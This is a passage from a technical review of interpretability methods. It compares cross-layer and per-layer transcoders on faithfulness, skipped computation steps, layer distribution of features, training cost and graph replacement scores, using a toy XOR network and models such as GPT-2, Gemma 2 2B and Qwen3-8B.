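$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

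If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. In the opposite case $f$ is 1, and if $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. So $e+f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ XOR $b$ is true, and $g+h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can erase one without touching the rest.

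Binary addition uses the same function. A position in a binary sum passes on a carry from its right-hand neighbour if exactly one of its two digits is 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be the digits in one position, and $c$ and $d$ the digits in the next. The function is true exactly when a carry entering from the right passes through both positions. In 01 + 10 with an incoming carry, for example, each position has a single 1, so the carry passes through both and the result is 100. The decimal counterpart is two neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. The toy network computes a signal that some adders use, but it is not itself an adder because it doesn't create carries or write out digits.

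Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT and a JumpReLU PLT, each with 32 features per layer, on the activations from all 16 possible inputs. They standardised the activations so that errors in the two layers counted equally. Both dictionaries reconstructed the network's MLP outputs perfectly, but used different steps to do so.

| | Hand-built network | PLT | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | four neurons detect the XORs | features reproduce $e$ to $h$ | eight features in use, which also write the final answer |
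| Second layer | one neuron combines the XORs | features read $e$ to $h$ and fire only when the answer is true | no active features |
| Steps from inputs to answer | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The CLT's eight features form a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and they write the intermediate values and the answer together. The other four each detect that an XOR is false and cancel the values that would otherwise be wrong. Only one feature is active when the answer is true, and two or three when it is false.

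A simplified version shows why reconstruction cannot reveal the difference. The feature $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three more features with the signs rearranged cover the other cases where $i$ is true. The four features sum to $i$ on every input, although none uses $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

The network itself does use the intermediate steps. When Lange and colleagues cut the connection between its two layers, it could no longer compute the answer. If the CLT's circuit were accurate, the cut would have made no difference, because in that circuit the answer comes straight from the inputs.

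The PLT found the real second step, because its second-layer encoder had non-zero weights only on the directions of $e$ to $h$. It could have used the four lookup features there instead, since the residual stream still contained $a$ to $d$ and just as few features would have been active at a time. The result is therefore evidence in favour of PLTs, though only from a single tiny network.

The problem's small size also favours a lookup table. The table needs four features to detect the true cases, while the real circuit has five neurons. If a carry had to pass through $n$ positions, the two-step circuit would need $2n+1$ neurons, but a clean lookup table would need $2^n$ features. With eight positions, that is 17 neurons against 256 features. The CLT also had 32 features available in its first layer, twice the number of inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible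 for larger problems, which would push a CLT towards keeping the intermediate steps.

### Whether unseen inputs would settle the matter

In an online discussion of the experiment, one commenter asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1. The commenter argued that if the CLT is unfaithful, it should be easy to find such inputs on which its replacement model and the original model give very different outputs, and one could then check whether the PLT does better on them. In this commenter's view, unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on inputs unlike those in training.

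Lange and colleagues agreed that the test was worth running and that a faithful replacement model should behave like the original on new data. They did not accept the test as a definition of faithfulness, because two different circuits can produce the same output for every input. For example, one model could multiply all numbers correctly by repeated addition, and another by the method taught in schools.

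The simplified lookup table illustrates their point. If all four inputs are between −1 and 1, it gives the same answer as the two-layer network, including on infinitely many inputs that neither transcoder saw in training. The two can differ only when an input is outside that range. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, for example, the network gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0. The trained CLT has a different set of eight features and might differ from the network even within that range, so the result of the proposed test would depend on the inputs chosen. Erasing $e$ to $h$ distinguishes the two mechanisms even on the original 16 inputs.

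Another commenter asked why the missing step should matter, since a single MLP layer can compute the whole function. Lange and colleagues answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that perfect reconstruction is not enough for that. The disagreement is partly about what the circuit is used for. A collapsed circuit is adequate for predicting the model's answers to ordinary sums, but not for working out what would happen if a carry signal were missing.

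### Ordinary transcoders can also be unfaithful

Lange and colleagues identify what a cross-layer transcoder leaves out by comparing it with per-layer transcoders. But a per-layer transcoder can also use a mechanism that the model lacks, as it did in Olah's absolute-value experiment.

The layer computes $y_i = |x_i|$ for each entry of a vector, which is the same as $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. In the training data, each entry is a random number between −1 and 1 with some fixed probability, and 0 otherwise. On such data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the two ReLU features per entry that the layer itself uses. Olah then added one repeated data point, $p$, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. With $p$ making up 5% of the data, a new feature appeared that fired on $p$ and wrote $p$:

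$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

This one feature replaced three on $p$. The ordinary features for the first three entries had also shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$. Whether such a feature formed depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strongly the training penalised active features.

The change in mechanism shows up when the input changes slightly. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorised feature's activation on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$. If the first entry of $p$ drops from 1 to 0.9, the real layer lowers the first output to 0.9 and leaves the other two at 1. The memorised feature's activation also falls to 0.9, but this lowers all three outputs.

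Olah's proposed fix uses this difference. The *Jacobian* of a layer is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes a little. *Jacobian matching* adds a term to the training loss that penalises the gap between the layer's table and the transcoder's:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Computing both tables in full would take a lot of computation, so the method multiplies each by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the right answer on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly rotated. A transcoder can partly get around this comparison by using barely active features with large weights. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that are only interference. He presented the work as preliminary,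 with low confidence in its claims.

Lange and colleagues' training set has only 16 inputs, so every input is a repeated data point. This makes a lookup table easier to learn, but repetition alone cannot explain the CLT's result, since the PLT saw the same 16 inputs and still found the second step. Olah's result is a reason to be careful with arithmetic sums that are common in text, because a transcoder of either kind might have a feature for 2+2 even if the model doesn't treat that sum specially.

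Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a larger test with known units in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. Its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model, so they can serve as a reference for checking learned features. They then trained an SAE and a PLT on the middle layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same number active at a time. For every real neuron, they found the dictionary feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.709 for the PLT and 0.465 for the SAE.

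A PLT matched the units that the model uses more closely than an SAE did, but the match was far from perfect even with ideal settings. Korznikov and colleagues did not train a CLT. Training one on this model would test for skipped steps in natural language with a known answer, which neither the Boolean network nor an ordinary language model allows.

### Where the features are in real models

If a CLT moves later computation into early features, it should have many active features in early layers and few in late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active per layer. Researchers usually train PLTs one layer at a time, but Lange and colleagues trained all the layers together on the sum of their losses to make the comparison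 with the CLT as close as possible.

The per-layer transcoders had a similar number of active features in every layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many as later layers, and the last layers had very few. Both were trained on the same model and data with the same method, so the cross-layer decoders probably caused this difference.

The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base show a different pattern. The table gives active features per token in each layer.

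| Model | Dictionary | Distribution over layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | JumpReLU PLTs, trained together | roughly even |
| GPT-2 small | JumpReLU CLT | highest in the first layer, often over three times later layers |
| Qwen3-8B | CLT with one TopK limit for all layers | 12–14 in most of layers 10–22, peak of 14.36 in layer 16, 0.90 in layer 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | JumpReLU CLT | from 1.35 to 28.49, with the peak also in layer 16 |

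Zhuo and colleagues also trained a CLT that had to use exactly 10 features in every layer. Its FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Across layers 5 to 27, FVU had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of features each layer received when the allocation was free, so the free allocation closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct.

Cross-layer decoders therefore do not always produce a first-layer peak. The activation function does not explain the difference, because the JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B also peaks in layer 16. Overall sparsity does not explain it either, since that CLT averages about 12.6 active features per layer, much like the one for GPT-2. The models differ in depth and size, and the training data differ too, so it is hard to say which of these matters.

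Both models have very few active features in their last layers, although most of these layers are not easy to reconstruct in Qwen3-8B. With a fixed 10 features per layer, the FVU was still around 25% in the last layers, except the final one, where it fell below 4%. Features from earlier layers reconstruct part of these outputs. When the number of active features could vary between layers, reconstruction improved in 27 layers and worsened by up to 2.2 percentage points in the last nine. The CLT is therefore more likely to miss a computation that the model performs late, or to represent it as a write from an earlier feature. Zhuo and colleagues did not train PLTs, so this model has no matched baseline, unlike GPT-2.

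Counting active features does not show how much each one matters for an answer. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, Lange and colleagues measured how much of the contribution to the top output came from features in the first $n$ layers:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \le n}\sum_{k \in E_l} w_k}{\sum_{l}\sum_{k \in E_l} w_k}$$

Here $E_l$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $l$, and $w_k$ is the weight of an edge. The prompts were a mix of memorised passages, sentences written for the test and random text from the internet. Lange and colleagues report 60 prompts in one place and 45 in another.

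The curve rose steadily with depth for the PLTs but jumped at the start for the CLT, with nearly the whole contribution coming from the first two layers. Some of the gap could come from differences in training, since Hanna and Piotrowski trained the CLT and Google DeepMind trained the PLTs.

The measure also favours early layers in any CLT. Suppose a feature reads in layer 1 and has its largest effect through what it writes in layer 20. The formula assigns all of that effect to layer 1, whereas a PLT copy of the feature in layer 20 would count towards layer 20. Even a CLT that merged only true repetitions would therefore have an earlier curve than a PLT. Repetition seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma 2 2B would then have to compute almost everything relevant to its answers in its first two layers. Features that fire on nearly every token may also contribute.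 They act like a constant and can add to the early share without taking over any step.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same problem in the weights. For each feature in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they calculated how much of its output goes to later layers:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{l' > l}\|W_{\text{dec}}^{l \to l'}\|^2}{\sum_{l' \ge l}\|W_{\text{dec}}^{l \to l'}\|^2}$$

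where $l$ is the layer in which the feature reads and $W_{\text{dec}}^{l \to l'}$ is its decoder vector for layer $l'$. They compared this ratio with how closely the feature's encoder matches that of a real neuron in layer $l$. The correlation was negative in all eight layers they examined, from −0.59 to −0.93. Features unlike any neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a separate group of features that did resemble neurons had ratios of around 0.5.

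They take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections do not follow the model's own computation. They base this partly on PLTs for Gemma 3 4B, where they compared Jacobians much as Olah proposes. The PLT's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real MLP's, and features that match neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own.

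The correlation in CLTs could also arise without skipped steps. If several layers compute one feature in parallel, a CLT feature that represents this correctly must write to all of them, and it need not resemble a single neuron in the first layer. Examining the weights is not enough to distinguish this case from a skipped step.

### Two explanations of one line in a software licence

One prompt shows how much the two kinds of circuit can differ. The MIT licence, a short legal text included with much open-source software, contains a list of verbs that ends "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether the model only recites the text from memory or also uses its general knowledge of grammar.

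In the PLT graph, two groups of late features at the word "or" combine to produce the answer. One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" or "install". Some direct connections from words typical of the licence may represent memorisation. On this reading, the general circuits are always active, and a few memorised features correct the result.

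The CLT graph also has features that promote forms of "sell" and one that fires on the commas in this particular list. These connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify a token or fire all the time. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group, and the graph appears to show only memorisation.

They then checked whether the present-tense features are specific to the licence. A language model wrote 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired at the expected position in 11 of the 20 prompts with lists and in none of the others. Steering the features with a factor of −0.7 changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence with a similar list, the same steering moved the predictions towards "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

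The features also fire on texts other than the MIT licence, which is fairly good evidence that they represent something general that the model responds to. If they had fired only on the licence, a CLT could reasonably have absorbed them into an earlier feature for it. As it is, absorbing them would hide a component that several texts share, just as the collapsed circuit for 6+9 hides the "ends in 5" feature.

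However, the steering result does not show how the model normally arrives at "sell". Changing a direction can alter the verb's form even if the model relies mainly on memory for this passage. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right here and the PLT could be showing structure that isn't in the model. A commenter suggested that this particular CLT had missed a middle-layer feature, and Lange and colleagues replied that their theory predicts that CLTs will miss such features. One example can't show that the training loss caused the omission, especially when the dictionaries came from different groups.

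A direct path in a graph does not prove that a dictionary skipped a step, because the model may use a direct route and an indirect one at once. In a 2025 review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". One path runs from Dallas through "Texas" features to "say Austin" features, while others go straight from Dallas to Austin. A model might similarly calculate a familiar sum in part and remember it in part.

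### Detecting and preventing skipped steps

Lange and colleagues suggest checking a CLT for layers where the model's neurons are clearly active but the dictionary has almost no features. As a causal test, they also recommend finding the layers that a cross-layer feature writes to and blocking what the earlier ones pass to the later ones. The behaviour should persist if the layers work in parallel and fail if a later layer transforms an earlier layer's result.

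The test works well in the Boolean network, but amplification makes its results harder to interpret. A layer that only strengthens an existing "ends in 5" signal also depends on receiving that signal, so blocking it would weaken the behaviour even though no new step is involved. Another clue, from Lange and colleagues, is whether the intermediate result has a very different direction from the final one. This clue is less decisive in real models, where features often change direction between layers, than in a network where a researcher chose every direction.

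Their preferred remedy, which they had not tried, is a sparsity penalty that adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the concatenated vector. A commenter who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with this penalty reported little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the penalty's tanh.

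The tanh may explain this result. The feature with four equal decoder vectors had a penalty of $\tanh(4)$, or 0.999, when the vectors were joined. Adding their lengths instead gives $\tanh(8)$, which is 1.000 to three decimal places. Four separate features would still have a total penalty of about 3.86, so the incentive to merge is almost unchanged. Applying the tanh to each decoder separately and then adding would raise the merged feature's penalty to 3.86, but it would also remove the incentive to merge real duplicates.

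Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would prevent a feature in layer 1 from replacing a step in layer 20. It would also save memory, since a model with 80 layers would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. Lindsey and colleagues list a restricted range among their open questions for this second reason. But the limit only prevents long jumps. In the four-layer example of 6+9, the collapsed feature writes to layers 1 to 4, so a window of five layers would still allow it. A chain of features, each writing within its own window, could also hide steps over a longer distance.

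Lange and colleagues also consider penalising large differences between layers in the number of active features. This penalty could force a dictionary to learn spurious features for a layer that does little, and the Qwen3-8B results show that layers differ greatly in how many features they need.

A more direct approach is to reward features whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer. Applying Jacobian matching to each layer of a CLT could serve a similar purpose. In the Boolean network, the second layer's output depends on $e$ to $h$ whenever the answer is true, but the CLT has no second-layer features, so it lacks this dependence. The added term would detect the missing step. It would also penalise a CLT for merging an amplified feature, because the output of a layer that amplifies a signal also depends on the layer's input.

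Skip connections avoid part of this conflict. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with an extra linear term:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}x$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer and $z$ the feature activations. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can copy, rotate or strengthen an existing signal, so the features can represent what is new in each layer. Because the matrix is linear, it cannot perform a step that needs a threshold, such as checking that two XORs are both true. A PLT with a skip connection could therefore avoid some repeated features, but it could not jump over a later layer. However, the matrix is dense, so a researcher cannot read the signals that pass through it as a short list of features.

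McDougall and colleagues also save time by initializing their CLTs with features from single-layer dictionaries. This could help preserve intermediate steps, because the features for them would exist from the start. But their method for avoiding duplicates might remove some of those features. For each feature it keeps, the method excludes the later features whose encoders align most closely with that feature's decoder. Such alignment can mean that the later feature repeats the earlier one, but it would also occur if the earlier feature activates a different one. In the ones-digit example, the decoder of "6 and 9" has to align with the encoder of "ends in 5" to activate it, so the method could discard "ends in 5" as a duplicate before training begins.

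## Size, sparsity and completeness of graphs on ordinary text

On real models, CLTs have generally produced shorter and more complete graphs than PLTs. The size of the advantage depends on whether researchers match the two on number of features, number of parameters or training compute.

### Ten million features each

Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on their 18-layer research model, each with 10 million features in total. They published example graphs with these scores:

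| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Each of these numbers comes from a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged results over 260 snippets of general text, but they report those averages only as plots. The CLT did better there too, and moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the two scores more than any other change of method. Larger dictionaries also helped, with diminishing returns.

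The two completeness scores are nearly equal, but the replacement scores are far apart. Path length can account for most of this. Completeness is roughly the share of a node's input that does not come from errors, so tracing the PLT graph back by one step keeps about 0.78 of the influence. Over 3.7 steps, this leaves

$$0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

and the same calculation for the CLT gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. Both are close to the reported scores of 0.37 and 0.61. The calculation is crude, since it treats all steps alike and borrows the path lengths from a different prompt. Still, combining the PLT's completeness with the CLT's path length already gives 0.56. Most of the CLT's higher replacement score therefore seems to come from having fewer steps at which errors can enter, and it should not count as separate evidence that the CLT captured more of the model's computation.

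The CLT did better than the PLTs on some measurements that do not depend on path length. With equal numbers of features, its replacement model matched the original model's top prediction more often than the PLTs' did. The CLT also had a better combination of reconstruction error and sparsity, with an error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token across all layers. Larger models are harder to reconstruct. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% with 235 active features per token.

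Ameisen and colleagues also had a language model rate how interpretable the features were. CLT features scored higher than PLT features, and both scored much higher than the model's own neurons, even after the researchers set weak neuron activations to zero.

### The Copenhagen chain

Paths are longer on average in the PLT graph partly because it contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapses into layer 1. The PLT's average path length is only 3.7 because the graph also has much shorter paths.

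The collapsed chain is easier to read and also loses less influence to errors. If each step keeps 78% of the influence, a seven-step path keeps only 18%, while a two-step path keeps 61%. A long chain of copies can therefore describe the model accurately and still add little to a PLT's replacement score.

But the CLT graph also leaves out the feedback between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Suppressing the Denmark features halfway through the model could test whether the model itself has this feedback. Later Copenhagen features should then weaken if the PLT graph is right, but not if the CLT graph is.

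Researchers can make a PLT graph almost as readable as a CLT graph by grouping the Copenhagen features into one supernode. This takes manual work and does not improve the replacement score, but they can expand the group to see how its members interact. A CLT merges the features during training, and researchers cannot separate them from the graph alone.

### What the extra decoders cost

A CLT for a model with $L$ MLP layers has $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while a set of PLTs has $L$. Both have $L$ encoder matrices. With the same number of features in every layer, the CLT therefore has

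$$\frac{L + L(L+1)/2}{2L} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

times as many parameters, leaving aside biases and thresholds.

| Model | MLP layers | PLT decoder matrices | CLT decoder matrices | CLT parameters relative to PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 78 | 3.75 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 16 | 136 | 4.75 times |
| 18-layer research model | 17 | 17 | 153 | 5 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 26 | 351 | 7.25 times |
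| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 36 | 666 | 9.75 times |

The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so it counts as having 17 layers. In the comparison with 10 million features each, the CLT therefore had about five times as many parameters as the PLTs. For Qwen3-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, a CLT with 32,768 features per layer has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Qwen3-8B itself.

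Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours. Computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. PLTs for Gemma 2 2B with the same number of features would have about a seventh as many parameters as the CLT, so training them on the same number of tokens would take about 29 hours. For the same money as the CLT, one could train PLTs with about seven times as many features.

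Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on some measures and about as well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT needs far fewer features for the same performance. They consider CLTs at least as compute-efficient as PLTs, but add that another group might find PLTs easier to build and still get interesting results.

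Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Storing the activations would have taken about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4.

Better software can make training faster. A simple implementation multiplies by every decoder vector, although nearly all features are inactive on any given token. Zhuo and colleagues cut the time per training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds on 128 chips by exchanging and decoding only the active features. This method helps CLTs more than PLTs because decoders make up a larger share of a CLT.

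Cost probably also limits which CLTs are publicly available. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a page that accompanies the release, lists CLTs only for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion parameters).

### GPT-2 and Llama with equal numbers of parameters

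Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations repeated the comparison on open models in 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens and scored the graphs on 260 prompts. The PLTs had four times as many features per layer as the CLTs (131,072 against 32,768), but the dictionaries were similar in size, with about 2.4 billion parameters for the PLTs and 2.3 billion for the CLTs.

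CLTs still had higher replacement scores than PLTs in the range that matters most for circuits, up to a few hundred active features per token, though Lindsey and colleagues stress that the gap was not dramatic. CLTs also scored higher on Llama 3.2 1B.

This is better evidence for CLTs than the comparison with equal numbers of features, because extra parameters cannot explain the result. But counting active features still favours CLTs, because a feature that writes to many layers counts only once. A CLT can therefore have more distinct features for the same count. This advantage is real if the merged features were copies of each other, but misleading if some of them were separate steps.

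The advantage may be smaller outside language. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) compared a CLT and PLTs with the same TopK sparsity in an image classifier, and the two behaved very similarly.

The classifier stayed close to its original accuracy when either kind of transcoder replaced only late layers, but it lost accuracy when either kind replaced every layer at every position in the image.

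To get a small graph, one can train a dictionary with few active features, or train a denser one and prune its graph harder. Lindsey and colleagues also found that a combination worked best, with about five to ten times as many active features in training as one wants to keep after pruning (for example, 250 to 500 per token to end up with 50). Comparisons of graph size should therefore use pruned graphs, because a dictionary with more active features in training can give the better small graph.

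### Cheaper substitutes for cross-layer decoders

A PLT with a linear skip connection could in theory do much of what a CLT does, using less compute. The output of a layer 3 feature also passes through the skip matrices of layers 4, 5 and so on, which gives the feature something like a decoder for each later layer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that on GPT-2, skip connections lowered reconstruction error at a given sparsity but generally did not improve the replacement score. Skip PLTs mostly scored lower than ordinary PLTs, except when very few features were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs had some advantage over ordinary PLTs, though a smaller one than CLTs had.

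This is probably because a skip matrix carries forward everything in its input, including the errors of earlier layers. Suppose it correctly supplies 10 units of an MLP's output, 7 from earlier features and 3 from earlier errors. The reconstruction error falls by the full 10 units, but only 7 can be traced back to features. The other 3 lead to error nodes and lower the replacement score.

*Incremental CLTs* save parameters by sharing decoders. Each layer has a single decoder matrix, as in a PLT, and each feature has an encoder in every layer. The feature's activation is a running total of what its encoders have detected, and each layer multiplies this total by its own decoder. These dictionaries scored about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With a skip connection, they were comparable to CLTs, a result that Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating.

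A variant that gave each feature one decoder vector for all layers, with an adjustable scale and offset for each layer, did no better than the incremental version. Features often change direction from layer to layer, which may be why a single vector is not enough.

Training for better predictions did not improve the replacement score either. Lindsey and colleagues further trained a skip PLT for GPT-2 to bring its replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of predicted probabilities, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance hardly changed (0.226 to 0.230), but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

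Lower reconstruction error usually goes with a higher replacement score within one architecture, but not across architectures. If a paper reports only reconstruction error, readers therefore can't tell which dictionary would give the more complete graph.

### Four activation rules for the same CLT

The rule that determines which features are active also affects the scores. Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base with the same data and 32,768 features per layer, and compared their graphs on the same 100 prompts.

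| Activation rule | Active features per token, all layers | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 features in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK over all layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK over all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

During training, BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Outside training there is no such batch, and each feature needs a fixed threshold. The estimated thresholds were too high, especially for rare features. As a result, the average number of active features fell from 360 to 289, and the FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%.

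The two TopK versions differ only in whether the limit applies to each layer or to all layers together. Applying it to all layers together raises the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902. Small differences in completeness compound along a path. After five steps, 0.57 of the influence remains if each step keeps 0.894 of it, compared with 0.60 if each step keeps 0.902.

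When a CLT and PLTs use different activation rules, researchers comparing them could mistake an effect of this size for an effect of the architecture. The JumpReLU CLT is also another example of reconstruction error and replacement score ranking models differently. It had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

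The ranking of the activation rules is not settled. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues got their best CLTs with JumpReLU, though they found that it needs careful tuning. Zhuo and colleagues used a different sparsity penalty, which fades as the number of active features approaches its target. Their JumpReLU CLT never reached the target of 360, and 41.2% of its features had stopped firing, compared with about 3% in the TopK versions. Its poor reconstruction may therefore be due more to this training recipe than to JumpReLU.

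In the range that Zhuo and colleagues tested, doubling the number of features in the dictionary lowered the FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%.

Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are well above the scores for Qwen3-8B and the 18-layer model, but the models, prompts and numbers of features all differ.

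### Sparse autoencoders against transcoders

Replacement and completeness scores have no direct counterpart for SAEs, which leave the MLP layers in place. Researchers have instead compared SAEs and PLTs one layer at a time, measuring how interpretable the features are and how much worse the model predicts text when the dictionary's output replaces the real MLP output.

An SAE trained on MLP outputs has an easier task than a transcoder, because its input is the same vector it has to reconstruct. Dunefsky and colleagues nevertheless found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B at similar sparsity. They chose the learning rate by testing transcoders and used it for both, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

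They also rated 50 random features of each kind for Pythia-410M without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. For this test, they trained the SAE on MLP inputs so that both encoders received the same vectors.

| Rating | PLT | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features out of 50 could easily be due to chance. The SAE and the transcoder differed more clearly in how many of their interpretable features appeared to fire on a single token regardless of context, with 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder.

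The prediction result was the opposite on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on MLP outputs did at the same sparsity. This may be because Gemma's MLPs have a gating mechanism that GPT-2's lack, which may make them harder to imitate. The SAEs may also have gained more from JumpReLU and other newer training methods, or one of the implementations may have contained an error.

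In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with plain and skip transcoders, using the same TopK rule and training data. They had one language model write an explanation of each feature from examples, then tested the explanation. In the *fuzzing* test, a language model uses the explanation to judge whether the highlighted words in a text activate the feature.

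| Model | Active features | Fuzzing accuracy: SAE / PLT / skip PLT | Increase in loss: SAE / PLT / skip PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% / 85.4% / 86.4% | 1.10% / 1.23% / 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% / 83.7% / 86.9% | 0.79% / 1.46% / 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% / – / 89.5% | 0.49% / – / 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% / – / 85.7% | 1.50% / – / 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% / – / 84.6% | 1.60% / – / 0.53% |

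Transcoder features were easier to explain in every case. But on Pythia-160M, plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs, which agrees with the earlier result for Gemma 2 2B. Skip transcoders raised it less than SAEs in all five rows. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes the skip connection as fixing a weakness of plain transcoders. Paulo and colleagues did not train a plain transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on that model comes from the skip connection.

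Paulo and colleagues expected the lower error of skip transcoders to make them better for finding circuits as well, but the later results on GPT-2 do not support this. For circuit analysis, interpretable features and fixed edge weights are stronger reasons to choose transcoders over SAEs than more accurate reconstruction is.

Automated interpretability scores also warrant some caution, because a feature can be easy to describe without being something the model uses. Shi and colleagues point to an experiment in which SAEs whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several automated interpretability tests.

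### How much carries over to arithmetic

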